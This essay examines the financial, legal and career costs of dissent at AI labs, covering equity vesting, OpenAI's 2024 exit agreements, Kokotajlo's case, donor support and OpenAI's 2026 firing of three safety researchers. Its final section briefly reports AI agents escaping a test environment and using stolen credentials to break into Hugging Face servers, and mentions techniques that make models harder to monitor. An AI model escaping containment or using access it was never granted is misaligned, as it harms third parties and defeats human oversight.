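# Public recognition, donor support and the cost of dissent at AI labs

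## What dissent costs an AI employee, and what counts as support

Employees of the companies that build the most advanced AI systems, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, have at times criticised their employers over safety, secrecy or the pace of development. Dissent here means criticism that a current or former employee makes openly inside the company, to authorities or in public. Whistleblowing is the narrower act of disclosing suspected wrongdoing or danger to someone able to act on it. Since 2024 some dissenters have received honours, press attention, offers of money to replace lost shares, grants, or new organisations to run. Observers disagree about whether this help has reduced what employees lose by speaking out, and whether it reaches little-known employees. Much depends on what an employee stands to lose, and at an AI company the largest potential loss is often stock.

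### Equity, vesting and the right to sell

AI companies pay their staff a salary and equity, meaning shares in the company or units whose value follows the company's. When Anthropic listed on the Nasdaq in November 2026, its roughly 5,300 employees reportedly held $232 billion in equity between them, according to Compton (2026), in *Anthropic IPO turns thousands of tech workers into overnight millionaires, reports say*. That is a mean of about $44 million per employee, though the typical holding is probably much smaller, since people who joined early received their shares at far lower prices.

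Employees earn a grant of equity in instalments by staying at the company, a process known as vesting. Suppose an engineer receives shares worth $4 million that vest evenly over four years. If she resigns after two years, she keeps the vested half and forfeits the unvested half. Unvested shares normally go back to the company whenever anyone leaves, for whatever reason, so she loses them even if nobody punishes her. Mills (2026) reported in *Scoop* that Jacob Coxon, a researcher who resigned from Anthropic in September 2026 with a public warning about AI, gave up his equity to leave.

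Many grants also have a cliff, an initial period in which nothing vests. The industry standard is twelve months. OpenAI cut its cliff to six months in April 2025 and told staff that December that it was ending the cliff, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI to End Equity Vesting Period for Employees, WSJ Says* (2025). The stated aim was to let new employees take risks without fearing dismissal before their first shares vested, according to *Amid talent war, OpenAI ends new hire vesting restriction* (Nusca, 2025), which cites the Wall Street Journal. OpenAI made the change to compete for talent, but a new hire who loses her job in the fifth month for speaking out may now leave with some equity, where before she would have left with none.

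Unvested equity becomes more expensive to give up as the company grows. *AI liquidity* (Wilson, 2026) reports that investors valued Anthropic at $58 billion before its first share buyback in May 2025 and at $900 billion by June 2026. A grant worth $1 million at the first valuation would have been worth about $15 million at the second, less some dilution from shares Anthropic issued in between. Two employees with identical contracts can therefore lose very different amounts by resigning a year apart.

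Employees can't freely turn vested shares into cash either, because a private company's shares do not trade on an exchange and the company controls who may sell and when. Staff mostly wait for a tender offer, a sale arranged by the company in which it or an outside investor buys shares at a set price. By June 2026, OpenAI had completed at least eight such sales in five years, which brought its employees more than $9 billion, according to figures Wilson cites. Later in 2026, OpenAI itself bought about $7 billion of shares from current and former staff, according to Calcalist's *OpenAI lets employees cash out $7 billion as IPO plans remain uncertain*.

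*Hundreds of OpenAI's current and ex-employees* (Goldman, 2024) shows how the rules of a share sale can put people who have left at a disadvantage. In December 2024 the Japanese investor SoftBank offered $210 a share to roughly 400 current and former OpenAI employees. Only people who had received their stock units more than two years earlier could take part, and each could sell at most $10 million. If sellers offered more stock than SoftBank wanted, current employees had priority and former employees could count on selling only $2 million each. The eligible stock was worth $2 billion and SoftBank had agreed to buy $1.6 billion, so if everyone had tried to sell all their eligible stock, former employees would have been left with the unsold $400 million.

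Employees may owe tax on stock before they can sell any of it, as Wilson notes, so a dissenter can own valuable stock but lack the cash for a lawyer. How much the owner keeps after tax also depends on the type of equity. OpenAI's older grants were profit participation units, which usually attract capital gains tax on sale. Its newer restricted stock units, which are promises to deliver shares later, can attract ordinary income tax when a sale becomes possible, according to *A Thoughtful Approach to Liquidity at OpenAI* (2026), a brochure from the wealth adviser Aspiriant.

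A stock market listing removes most of the company's control over share sales. Anthropic's shares had no public market before November 2026, according to its *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026). Even after a listing, a lock-up delays sales by insiders. Under the terms in EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Outlines Early Resale Dates as Selby Warns on AI Market* (2026), current and former staff could sell a limited portion from the first trading day, and more shares would become eligible in stages up to 76 days after the date of the prospectus. Once those restrictions end, former employees should be able to sell vested shares without waiting for a tender offer. OpenAI's staff will wait longer. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, called September 2026 an "ill-advised moment to go public" (Garfinkle, 2026, *Sam Altman says OpenAI’s IPO window has been pushed to 2027*), and EconoTimes'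 *OpenAI Delays IPO to First Half of 2027 as Fundraising Continues* (2026) gives the first half of 2027 as the new target.

### OpenAI's exit agreements and the "right to warn"

In May 2024 the journalist Kelsey Piper reported in Vox that OpenAI's exit papers contained a lifelong non-disparagement agreement, which barred departing staff from criticising the company or even admitting that the agreement existed. Anyone who refused to sign, or who signed and then broke the agreement, could lose all their vested equity (Piper, quoted in Willison 2024). Silicon Valley companies seldom go this far, according to AllSides' *Leaked OpenAI documents reveal aggressive tactics toward former employees* (2024). Employees who resign expect to lose unvested shares, but OpenAI was threatening to take shares they had already earned.

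Few employees expected the ban on criticism, which appeared in the release they were given to sign on leaving. Their employment contracts mentioned only that they would have to sign a "general release" or give up their units, and a general release is ordinarily just a waiver of legal claims. In *Call for attorneys for OpenAI employees and ex-employees*, an online appeal for legal help, one commenter argued that contract law would not uphold such a surprise, but conceded that they had not seen the contracts or researched California law.

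Piper's second report, which the blog post *OpenAI Documents Reveal Punitive Tactics Toward Former Employees* quotes at length, described the pressure on people who hesitated to sign. In two cases the papers expired after seven days, which left little time to find an outside lawyer. Most people signed, but one man refused and sought legal counsel. OpenAI then stopped threatening to cancel his equity and told him instead that it could keep him from selling it. For someone who owns shares in a private company, the second threat is nearly as bad as the first.

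OpenAI withdrew the terms within a week of the first report. Altman wrote that the company had never taken back anyone's vested equity and that he had not known about the provision. Gizmodo reported that leaked documents suggested he had known, since he and other senior executives had signed papers containing such terms. On 23 May the company assured former employees that it had not cancelled any vested units and would not. It also promised to remove non-disparagement clauses from its exit papers and to release former employees from the ones they had signed, unless the clause was mutual, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Releases Former Staffers From Non-Disparagement Clauses* (2024).

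OpenAI also restricted who could sell their equity and how much. CNBC's *OpenAI walks back controversial stock sale policies* (2024) reports that in at least two earlier tender offers, current employees could sell up to $10 million each and former employees up to $2 million. OpenAI had also excluded former employees who worked for competitors, and its documents allowed it to buy back units at "fair market value" whenever it chose. In late May, one former employee wrote to the company that he could not yet feel safe from retaliation through his vested equity, according to correspondence he shared with CNBC. In June, OpenAI set the same sale limit for current and former employees, readmitted people working for competitors and gave up forced buybacks. Current staff kept their priority in oversubscribed sales, and that rule applied in the SoftBank offer six months later.

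These were one company's promises, and they did not change the law. The legal researchers Bullock and Arnold (2025) point out in *Protecting AI Whistleblowers* that any AI company could propose similar terms. A court might refuse to enforce such terms against a genuine whistleblower, but the prospect of a lawsuit can keep people quiet even if the company would eventually lose.

On 4 June 2024 thirteen current and former employees, eleven from OpenAI and two from Google DeepMind, published the first collective demand for protection. *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (Hilton, Kokotajlo, Kumar and colleagues, 2024) asked AI companies to stop using non-disparagement agreements to block criticism about risk, and to stop withholding vested benefits in retaliation for it. The signatories wanted an anonymous channel to the board, regulators and an independent expert body, and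 a culture that tolerates open criticism. They also asked companies not to punish people who publish confidential information about risks after other channels have failed. They argued that existing whistleblower law was not enough because it concentrates on illegal conduct, and many of the risks that worried them involved no lawbreaking. Daniel Kokotajlo, who had refused OpenAI's exit agreement, signed by name. The four signatories still working at OpenAI signed anonymously.

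### The losses, and what could offset them

Forfeited equity is the easiest loss for outsiders to value. An employee can lose equity if the company takes back vested shares, as OpenAI threatened to do, or if the employee leaves before shares vest. Outsiders can support the employee by promising to replace some or all of the lost value, but they have to set a valuation date. A payment fixed on the day of resignation may fall far short of what the shares would have been worth two years later, or may exceed it if the company's value collapses.

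Future pay, as distinct from unvested equity, is the salary and new stock grants an employee would have received by staying. A job at a rival lab can replace both, while a job at a nonprofit can replace only the salary, generally at a lower level, because nonprofits have no shares to give. Grants from philanthropists or foundations can cover living costs or fund a project while the dissenter looks for a permanent job.

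Legal fees tend to come early, since an employee needs advice before signing an exit agreement or deciding what she may reveal. A legal defence fund, which is a nonprofit fund that pays whistleblowers' legal or other costs, can cover these fees. Lawyers can also help by working for free. The Harvard law professor Lawrence Lessig represented some of the employees behind the right to warn letter, as he discussed in Frazier, Lessig and Patja (2024), *Larry Lessig on the Right to Warn of AI Dangers*. The timing of this help matters almost as much as the amount, because a grant that arrives a year later is no use to someone who has seven days to respond to a contract.

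Lost references and jobs are harder to count, partly because rejected applicants rarely learn the reason. A former manager may decline to recommend a dissenter, and another employer may worry about hiring someone who criticised the last one. Recognition helps offset this loss. Honours, press coverage and invitations to testify pay little or nothing, but they make a person known to funders and to employers who value candour. A few dissenters find a post at a new organisation as a result, sometimes one they founded.

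An employee who dissents may also lose friends. Colleagues who stay at the company may take public criticism as an accusation against themselves, and they often own shares whose price it could hurt. Money does not replace these friendships, but public honours and friendship with other dissenters may soften the loss, though nobody can say with much confidence by how much.

### Staying, resigning and disclosing

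How many of these losses an employee faces depends on what she does. She can criticise the company and stay. When Coxon resigned, Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic (research on making AI systems behave as intended), replied publicly that Coxon was correct and that the company did not yet have a plan (Stanciuc, 2026, *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*). An employee who does this keeps earning her salary and shares for as long as the company tolerates the criticism, but she risks being dismissed or gradually losing influence and chances of promotion. A senior researcher who is hard to replace probably runs less risk than a contractor. Anonymity also reduces the risk, but an anonymous signatory gives up most of the recognition that might have brought support.

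An employee who resigns in public is certain to lose their salary and unvested shares, which other dissenters only risk losing. But they can do this without revealing any secrets. Platformer's *What aren’t the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* quotes Kokotajlo's remark in the New York Times that OpenAI's people "are recklessly racing to be the first there". The remark was an opinion about the company and contained no internal document or test result.

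Disclosing confidential information carries the greatest legal risk, because the company may sue for breach of contract or over trade secrets. Protection depends on what the employee reveals and to whom. Bullock and Arnold imagine a company that misrepresents the results of a dangerous safety test, and an employee who reports the truth in confidence to a government agency. In mid-2025, they doubted she would have any legal recourse if the company fired her, because California's existing statute covered only reports of lawbreaking. The AI Whistleblower Protection Act, a bill then before Congress, would have protected her for reporting a "substantial and specific" danger to officials or within the company, but probably not for telling a journalist. The signatories of the right to warn letter partly accepted this distinction, agreeing that employees should first try an adequate anonymous channel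 where one exists.

### Net cost, before and after

The cost of dissent to a particular person is what remains after support:

*Net cost = total losses − support received*

Suppose an engineer resigns in public and loses $2 million in unvested shares, $300,000 in pay while he looks for work and $200,000 in legal fees, a total of $2.5 million. If donors then give him $1.5 million, his net cost is $1 million, plus whatever value he puts on the friends and references he lost.

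He could not have done that sum before he resigned, because he did not know that the money would come. An employee who is still deciding can count support only at its value multiplied by the chance of getting it:

*Expected net cost = total losses − (value of support × chance of receiving it)*

With a one in ten chance of the same $1.5 million, support lowers the expected cost by only $150,000, to $2.35 million. Possible losses, such as those from a lawsuit, also need to be weighted by their probability. Even this calculation probably makes the position of someone with a mortgage and few savings look better than it is, because a small chance of a large payment is worth less to them than its average value.

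A second engineer who faces identical losses would receive none of the first engineer's $1.5 million. His payment lowers her expected cost only if it raises her estimate of her own chances of being paid. If the donors paid privately and she never hears of it, her expected cost stays at $2.35 million. If she reads about the payment and concludes that she would have an even chance of the same treatment, her expected cost falls to $1.75 million. If she instead concludes that the donors paid because he was well known, or because his was the first case of its kind, she has no reason to change her estimate. A fund that publishes its criteria and commits money in advance could raise her estimate before anyone has resigned, provided that she knows of the fund and believes it would pay someone like her.

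## The view that support has made speaking out cheaper

People who believe that dissent has become less risky point to what happened to the dissenters. Several researchers have criticised OpenAI or Anthropic and gone on to prominent new jobs. An engineer who once assumed that public criticism would finish her career would see this and think her own chances were better, even though nobody had promised her anything.

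The argument fails if any of several premises is false. Support has to be large enough to matter to someone giving up an AI company's pay. Employees have to hear about it and believe that people like them would get it too. What they stand to lose also can't have grown faster than the support, which is a hard condition to meet now that stakes at the leading labs often run to millions of dollars.

Support can also make dissent less risky without compensating anyone. If press attention embarrasses a company into dropping a threat, its employees have less to lose by speaking out. And if future employers come to distrust people who signed away their right to criticise, keeping quiet can also hurt a person's career.

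An early version of the argument appeared in the spring of 2024 on LessWrong, a forum popular with AI safety researchers. A user called simeon_c proposed that funders give Daniel Kokotajlo "some money or social reward" for leaving OpenAI without signing its exit agreement. He also wanted the reward to encourage future safety researchers to refuse such agreements. Another commenter added that people who left later might be less willing than Kokotajlo to make a personal sacrifice for the public good, so a reward could be worth setting up even if he had not needed one.

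Others in the same discussion wanted staying silent to have consequences. One commenter argued that anyone who had signed a non-disparagement agreement with a major AI company should probably be ruled out of leadership positions in AI safety, especially in policy. The commenter at first included non-disclosure agreements too, but a user named Buck objected. He had signed several ordinary confidentiality agreements with OpenAI, one of them just to visit the office for a talk, and saw nothing wrong with them. But he agreed that a secret promise not to criticise should disqualify people from roles where others might read their silence as approval. A norm like that would bring the drawbacks of keeping quiet closer to those of speaking out for an employee who hopes to work at an AI safety nonprofit one day, but it would matter little to an engineer who plans to stay in industry.

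A critic of the dissenters can agree that support has made speaking out easier and dislike the result. If warnings about AI lead to grants and magazine profiles, an ambitious employee has a reason to issue them whether or not she believes them. A June 2024 New York Times story carried by the NZ Herald noted that some of the former OpenAI employees who had gone public had ties to effective altruism, a philanthropic movement that has paid for much of the work on AI risk. According to the story, critics accuse the movement of promoting doomsday scenarios. That criticism is about the movement's message, but it could easily be extended to the funding it provides.

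### Daniel Kokotajlo's equity

Supporters of this view most naturally cite Kokotajlo's case, which people often retell inaccurately. He joined OpenAI in 2022 as a governance researcher to forecast AI progress. In 2023 he told Sam Altman that the company should "pivot to safety" and spend more effort on guarding against AI's risks. By his account, Altman claimed to agree, but little changed. Kokotajlo resigned in April 2024, telling his team by email that he had "lost confidence that OpenAI will behave responsibly", and he refused to sign the exit papers.

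When Kokotajlo joined the LessWrong discussion, he said that the equity he had given up was hard to value but "probably would have been about 85% of my family's net worth at least". A reader asked whether this was like a family with $100 giving up $85, or a family with $15 giving up another $85. Kokotajlo confirmed the second reading, so by his estimate the equity was worth more than five times everything else the family owned.

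He later told the New York Times that his vested equity was worth roughly $1.7 million. TIME's *Daniel Kokotajlo* (2024) gives the figure as about $2 million. If $1.7 million was 85% of the total, the family would have had about $2 million with the equity and $300,000 without it. One participant in the forum discussion had suspected that he meant unvested stock, but the newspaper's account rules that out, since it describes the equity as vested and says he was prepared to forfeit it by not signing.

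The proposals to repay Kokotajlo made little progress. The user simeon_c thought covering the whole loss might be too much for funders and suggested they pay part of it. Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum, asked Kokotajlo how much he had passed up and said he might try to raise "some substantial fraction" of it to set a precedent.

Another commenter doubted that this was the best use of donors' money and suggested funding a lawsuit against OpenAI instead. A court ruling that the company could not take back vested equity would protect every former employee, whereas someone leaving might never hear that strangers were willing to raise money for people in her position. Compensation would also let OpenAI keep the equity it had cancelled, so donors would in effect be paying for the company's threat. Habryka replied that a legal defence was probably a slightly better use of funds, but he guessed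 that both were worth funding. A would-be donor who knew of one other interested person asked him to announce any opportunity to donate, and he agreed to try.

Nobody in the discussion went on to name a sum, and there is no sign that anyone made Kokotajlo a firm offer or paid him for his equity. He had not asked for payment. "We are doing fine, please don't worry about us", he wrote. He also said he didn't know whether the sacrifice had been worth it and was "a bit scared of media attention". He had expected to bear the loss himself, and neither a promise of money nor a wish for publicity seems to have led him to refuse.

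In the end Kokotajlo did not have to give up his vested equity. On 23 May 2024 OpenAI promised not to cancel vested units "regardless of whether you executed the agreement", according to a message that Bloomberg reviewed. The promise covered people who had refused to sign, and Kokotajlo confirmed the same month that he still had his vested equity. He presumably lost whatever had not yet vested when he resigned, but he has not given a figure. Summaries that say he gave up $2 million are therefore wrong. The careers nonprofit 80,000 Hours describes him more accurately in an interview as having risked giving up millions.

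The reversal supports the optimistic view better than a donation would have. Suppose that in April 2024 another OpenAI employee held $1.7 million in vested equity and thought it 80% likely that the company would cancel it if she refused to sign. Her expected loss from refusing was $1.36 million. If the public promise of late May reduced her estimate to 5%, her expected loss fell to $85,000 without any philanthropist spending money. The promise also covered employees unknown to the press, but it did not protect unvested equity.

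It is unclear how much Kokotajlo's supporters contributed to this. simeon_c later wrote that the 85% figure had spread widely on Twitter and made Kokotajlo "a bit of a heroic figure", and that Kelsey Piper's reporting for Vox then pushed OpenAI to give back his units. He thought Piper had probably got early hints from the forum discussion, and asked her to confirm or deny it. She did not reply there, and some readers marked their disagreement with him. Piper also had leaked documents and accounts from several former employees, so the discussion was at most one of several leads. It is much more plausible that press attention forced the reversal, because OpenAI changed its position within days of the first article.

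### The AI Futures Project

On 5 September 2024, only five months after Kokotajlo resigned from OpenAI, TIME named him one of the 100 most influential people in AI. His profile opens with his refusal to sign, which TIME credits with fuelling a wider conversation about AI safety and corporate responsibility. TIME honoured him despite having a licensing and technology agreement with OpenAI, which it disclosed at the foot of the page.

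In October 2024 Kokotajlo founded a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, now called the AI Futures Project, to forecast how advanced AI might develop. Its best-known work is *AI 2027*, a detailed scenario published in April 2025. In it, AI companies automate their own research, the United States and China race each other, and AI systems surpass humans at everything around the end of 2027. The scenario has two endings, one in which the race continues and one in which the leading company slows down. Kokotajlo has since moved his own median estimate for human-level AI into the 2030s.

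The scenario reached a very large audience for a think-tank forecast. About a million people visited the website in the first few weeks, according to 80,000 Hours, and video adaptations drew millions of views. The AI Futures Project (2025), in its appeal for donations on the charity funding site Manifund, listed a New York Times article, several podcasts and about 35 tabletop exercises, in which participants play presidents and chief executives during a fast AI transition. The team planned several more exercises for senior officials in Washington. Kokotajlo has also kept his public platform, and has since returned to a Lawfare podcast to discuss a later scenario in which the United States and China adopt far-reaching transparency about AI research to avoid a race.

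In the appeal, the AI Futures Project asked for between $1.9 million and $4.7 million to keep going until the end of 2026, depending on how many of up to five new researchers it hired. By September 2025 it had received $1.44 million from the Survival and Flourishing Fund, which distributes money for the Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn, and $3.05 million from private donors, for a total of $4.49 million. The fund's *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* gives a larger figure of $2,035,000 because it includes a $95,000 advance and a pledge to match up to $500,000 from other donors. That $2,035,000 was the largest award on the fund's published list that year, about 6% of the $34.33 million it recommended in all. The project still names the fund and one major individual donor as its main sources of money.

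The grant was for "general support" of an organisation with several employees, not compensation for lost equity. The fund's evaluators reached the amount by estimating how much good each extra dollar would do. Kokotajlo gets a salary and the freedom to work on what he thinks matters, but he can't treat the $4.49 million as his own.

One donor to Kokotajlo's project said that his dissent counted in its favor. Neel Nanda, a Google DeepMind researcher who also directs grants through Manifund, made what he called a token donation in 2025. He first praised the scenario and the team's track record, then added that Kokotajlo's reputation as a whistleblower who "tried to walk away from large amounts of money" could help the project win public and political attention. On that reasoning, Kokotajlo's refusal to sign had become a professional asset. Austin Chen, who approved the proposal for Manifund,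 gave other reasons, chiefly the team's accomplishments and the success of *AI 2027*. The large donors have not said publicly how much weight, if any, they gave to the way Kokotajlo left OpenAI.

### What happened to other public leavers

Kokotajlo's is only one case, and it ended unusually well. The table below covers seven other people who left OpenAI or Anthropic and publicly criticised the company or the industry. Those who resigned all gave up their pay and any unvested equity, so the third column lists only losses that someone has put a figure on.

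| Person | Departure and criticism | Loss with a known figure | Honour or platform | What came next | Who paid for it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| William Saunders | Resigned from OpenAI, February 2024; signed the right to warn letter | None | Testified to a US Senate subcommittee, September 2024 | Unclear | Unclear |
| Jan Leike | Resigned from OpenAI, May 2024; said safety had taken "a back seat to shiny products" | None | TIME's AI list, 2023 and 2024 | Alignment research at Anthropic | A rival lab |
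| Leopold Aschenbrenner | Fired by OpenAI, April 2024; criticised its security | Close to $1 million in equity, by his account | Wide readership for his essays, *Situational Awareness* | Founded an investment firm | Investors |
| Miles Brundage | Left OpenAI, October 2024; said no leading lab was ready for human-level AI | None | Press coverage | Founded the auditing institute AVERI | Donors |
| Steven Adler | Left OpenAI, late 2024; went public in January 2025 | None | Press coverage and newspaper essays | Independent writing | Unclear |
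| Mrinank Sharma | Resigned from Anthropic, February 2026, with a public letter | None | Press coverage | Said he hoped to study poetry | Unclear |
| Zoë Hitzig | Resigned from OpenAI, February 2026, over advertising in ChatGPT | None | Essay in the New York Times | Unclear | Unclear |

Brundage's institute is the clearest parallel to the AI Futures Project. He had advised OpenAI on its readiness for very capable AI and left on fairly friendly terms, saying he wanted more independence and freedom to publish. In January 2026 he launched AVERI, the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns for outside auditors to check AI companies' safety claims. By then it had raised $7.5 million of its $13 million target. The donors included Coefficient Giving, a large philanthropic funder formerly called Open Philanthropy, and current and former employees of leading AI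 companies. His case shows that donors will put substantial money behind a former insider. It is weaker evidence of what happens to someone who leaves on bad terms, because Brundage had no public fight with OpenAI over equity or secrets.

Leike moved from OpenAI to Anthropic without help from donors. He had co-led OpenAI's team on controlling future AI systems much more capable than people, and Anthropic hired him the month he resigned. *TIME100 Most Influential People in AI 2024*, a copy of the magazine's list by the blogger unclemartian (2025), already lists him as co-lead of alignment science there. An OpenAI employee could reasonably conclude from this that criticising one lab does not rule out being hired by another. But a rival lab has reason to hire a leading researcher whether or not he has criticised his former employer.

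Aschenbrenner did best financially, and again philanthropy had little to do with it. OpenAI fired him, and thezvi notes in *OpenAI #8* that the detailed account of why comes from Aschenbrenner himself. He says that a memo he sent to the board about weak security was part of the reason, but OpenAI has denied that his security concerns led to his dismissal. Two months later he published a long series of essays predicting very rapid AI progress, and he then started an investment fund based on those predictions. Its early backers included Patrick and John Collison, the founders of the payments company Stripe. Such investors expect returns, so although they may have admired his candour, they would hardly have invested if they had thought his forecasts worthless.

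The remaining cases look much less like rewards. When Adler announced his departure, he called the race towards human-level AI a "very risky gamble", and Nolan (2025) put the remark in the headline of *Another OpenAI researcher quits*. Adler has since written about AI safety independently. Sharma, who led a team working on safeguards at Anthropic, planned to leave the industry and study poetry. Press coverage brought all of them attention, but it is unclear whether anyone made up for the income they lost.

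With Kokotajlo included, donors clearly funded the next jobs of two of the eight people. A rival lab hired a third, and investors backed a fourth.

### Skills, contacts and expectations

The people in these cases were not ordinary employees, and their success may owe little to the support they received. Leike was on TIME's first AI list in 2023, while he was still at OpenAI and had not criticised it, so his place on the 2024 list can't simply have been a reward for speaking out. In 2021, before he joined OpenAI, Kokotajlo published a forecast that companies would turn language models into chatbots and spend more than $100 million on training a single model. The AI Futures Project cited this forecast to donors as evidence of his skill. During the forum discussion of his equity, one commenter already thought that he had a decent chance of a leadership or policy role in AI safety, and that few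 people were suited to such work. He may have had that opportunity whether or not he signed OpenAI's exit agreement.

Contacts probably helped as well. AI safety funding is a small field, and evaluators often know applicants' work first-hand. Zvi Mowshowitz, who had written at length about OpenAI's exit agreements as thezvi, was an evaluator in the 2025 round of the Survival and Flourishing Fund. Two other evaluators, Malo Bourgon and Nate Soares, led the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, where one of Kokotajlo's colleagues at the AI Futures Project had once done research. The fund has not published individual evaluators' views of the project. Their expertise is a good reason to consult them, but an infrastructure engineer who has never met any of these people would start from a much weaker position when seeking funding.

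The people in the known cases may also have given up less money than a typical dissenter would, because of when they left. Mills notes that earlier researchers who resigned over safety, particularly from Google, left after years of work and presumably after their stock had vested. People who wait until then have less to lose and more savings to live on, so they can afford to leave without support. Jacob Coxon, who left Anthropic before any of his equity there had vested, is an exception.

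The list of cases is also selective, because it contains only people whose departures became news. In August 2024 Kokotajlo estimated that only about 16 of roughly 30 OpenAI staff who had worked on the safety of human-level AI remained, according to Fortune (2024). "I think it's just people sort of individually giving up", he said. Many of those who left said nothing publicly. Measuring the effect of support would require comparing dissenters' later outcomes with those of similarly skilled colleagues who left quietly. Nobody appears to have made that comparison. Without it, the success of prominent dissenters doesn't show how much support helped them.

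Defenders of the optimistic view can reasonably reply that an employee deciding whether to speak does not need to know why Kokotajlo or Leike prospered. If she feared that every lab and funder would shun her, Leike's new job is evidence against that, whatever the reason he got it. She may also have known these people at work and be able to judge how closely she resembles them. A well-regarded safety researcher with a publication record and friends at nonprofits could resemble them closely, and should then be considerably more optimistic about her own prospects. Even someone less well placed can learn, for instance, that lawyers such as Lessig sometimes help dissenters for free.

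The reply establishes that visible success can lower the cost that employees expect, but their expectations may be inaccurate. Suppose an engineer would lose $1 million by resigning in public, and a new post or grant would be worth $800,000 to her. She sees that four people in the eight well-known cases found backing of some kind, so she gives herself an even chance of getting a post or grant. Her expected cost is then $600,000. But if funders and rival labs care mostly about reputation and contacts that she lacks, her real chance might be 5%. Her expected cost would then be $960,000, which is $360,000 more than she estimated.

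Experience would normally correct such a mistake, since colleagues who saw her go without help would lower their own estimates. Here the correction may come slowly, because dissenters who receive no support often receive no coverage either, and other employees are unlikely to hear of their cases.

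## The view that dissent is as costly as before, or costlier

People who doubt that dissent has become less risky point first to the employer's power. An AI company can dismiss an employee, cut off her access to its systems and stop her shares vesting in one afternoon. Journalists, donors and former colleagues may help her afterwards, but they cannot give her the job back.

Donors also have no obligation to support a dissenter. An employee can sue a company that breaks the terms of a share grant, but a philanthropist who paid for one dissenter's next project can turn down another for any reason or none.

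The prospect of support is therefore worth little to someone who still has her job. Suppose an engineer holds $3 million in unvested shares and thinks there is a 10% chance that her employer will fire her if she criticises a product launch. Her expected loss is $300,000. Suppose she also thinks that, if she were fired, there is a 10% chance that donors would choose to give her $500,000. That prospect is worth 10% × 10% × $500,000, or $5,000. Even if the $500,000 were guaranteed on dismissal, it would be worth only $50,000 to her before she spoke out. A law or a binding company rule that halved the chance of dismissal would be worth $150,000.

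Money also can't replace a dismissed researcher's access to the lab. A researcher who studies whether a company's newest model is safe needs the model, its test records and the colleagues who built it. If she is dismissed, she can still write essays or join a nonprofit, but she will see only what the company shows outsiders. For someone who joined a lab to make its models safer, that may be a bigger loss than the salary.

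The law restrains employers less than many employees may assume. Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI's safety firings raise awkward questions*, quotes Charlie Bullock of the legal research group LawAI, a co-author of the 2025 paper on AI whistleblowers. According to Bullock, the law protects Californian whistleblowers from dismissal when they disclose information to the government, to law enforcement or inside their company, but not when they go to the press or a private organisation. He thinks disclosures to outside safety groups probably shouldn't have legal protection, so he isn't endorsing the pessimists' complaint about the law. But the limit matters a good deal in AI safety, because much of the expertise outside the companies belongs to private nonprofits.

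### OpenAI's dismissal of three safety researchers

The case that pessimists now cite most readily began with a security incident that OpenAI revealed in July 2026. A swarm of its AI agents had escaped from a test environment and used stolen credentials to break into the servers of Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models, according to ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026). OpenAI gave two nonprofits, METR and Redwood Research, six days of access to investigate. METR, which evaluates whether people could lose control of AI systems, published a detailed report on the incident in late August.

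Around the start of October, OpenAI dismissed three employees who worked on safety. Tomek Korbak had been METR's technical contact during the investigation. Mikita Balesni had also worked on the investigation and was trying to get AI companies to agree to keep their models monitorable, meaning that people can read a model's intermediate reasoning for signs of misbehaviour. Jasmine Wang had co-led a programme on safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is safe enough to use, and had coined the term "pacing" for slowing the most advanced AI development so that safety work can catch up.

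The Wall Street Journal broke the news of the firings on 1 October, according to Forlini's *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over firing of safety team members* (2026). OpenAI said that the three had "mishandled sensitive information outside established company procedures" and broken the trust its work required. Bloomberg reported that some of the information was about the architecture of OpenAI's infrastructure, according to Nolan. The three had not commented publicly by 5 October, so for about a week readers had mainly the company's version. CBS News included the accusation in its headline, *OpenAI parts ways with 3 researchers it says mishandled sensitive information* (2026).

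On 8 October Korbak, Wang and Balesni published *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, a four-page letter to OpenAI's safety oversight bodies, and each posted a personal account on X. Korbak wrote that OpenAI's head of safety had called him into a meeting and told him that the company no longer trusted him, and that a security guard then took his badge and walked him out of the building. He wrote that the only reason he heard was how he had communicated with METR, and that nobody told him what he had said wrong or when, or put anything in writing. "Talking to METR was my job", he wrote. The letter adds that OpenAI was still drafting policies for the investigation while it was under way, and that he tried to follow the rules as they stood.

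Balesni gives a similar account. He says OpenAI told him in his exit call that he had been speaking too much to outside safety organisations, and implied that he had leaked intellectual property, which he denies. According to the letter, he discussed his work on monitorability with board members and top executives, kept his managers informed and removed sensitive details from documents before sharing them.

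Wang wrote that OpenAI's stated reason was her access to an executive's email. The company had given her that access for recruiting. When she no longer needed it, she asked the IT department to remove it, but IT did not. The executive's messages appeared in the same inbox as hers, and she opened a sensitive one by accident. She says she told the executive within minutes and asked IT again to remove her access.

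In the letter, the three also respond to rumours inside the company. On 1 September the news site The Information published an article about a technique behind OpenAI's Astra model that could make the model harder to monitor. The three deny being the source and say the article damaged their efforts to get companies to limit such techniques. They had also heard of allegations about a board-level memo, but OpenAI had never put those allegations to them.

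OpenAI replied publicly on 9 October that a "thorough investigation" had found breaches of clear policies, according to CBS News' *OpenAI defends firing AI safety researchers over alleged "breach of trust"* (2026). It called the matter a "breach of trust" and said that the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". It told Fortune that it had found a pattern of misconduct. NPR's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026) reports that the company also said the three fired employees had violated policies more than once and that the mishandling went beyond their work with an outside evaluator. OpenAI also released a memo in which an unnamed research leader had told staff, the day before the letter appeared, "We do not terminate employees for raising concerns".

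The Wall Street Journal reported more details on 22 October. According to a summary of that report in EconoTimes, *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Amid Dispute Over Outside Audits* (2026), OpenAI's security staff had asked the researchers to unlock their personal phones and found that some had used disappearing messages in chats with Ryan Greenblatt, an outside AI safety researcher. The chats were on Signal, an encrypted messaging app that OpenAI regarded as unapproved, though it said that using Signal was not the only reason for the firings. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Signal Chats* (2026) reports that the company suspected a leak of model designs. Its summary also wrongly places the dismissals after the arrest of an OpenAI engineer accused of bugging an executive meeting room. The arrest came later, on 9 October, and nothing published connects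 the three researchers to it.

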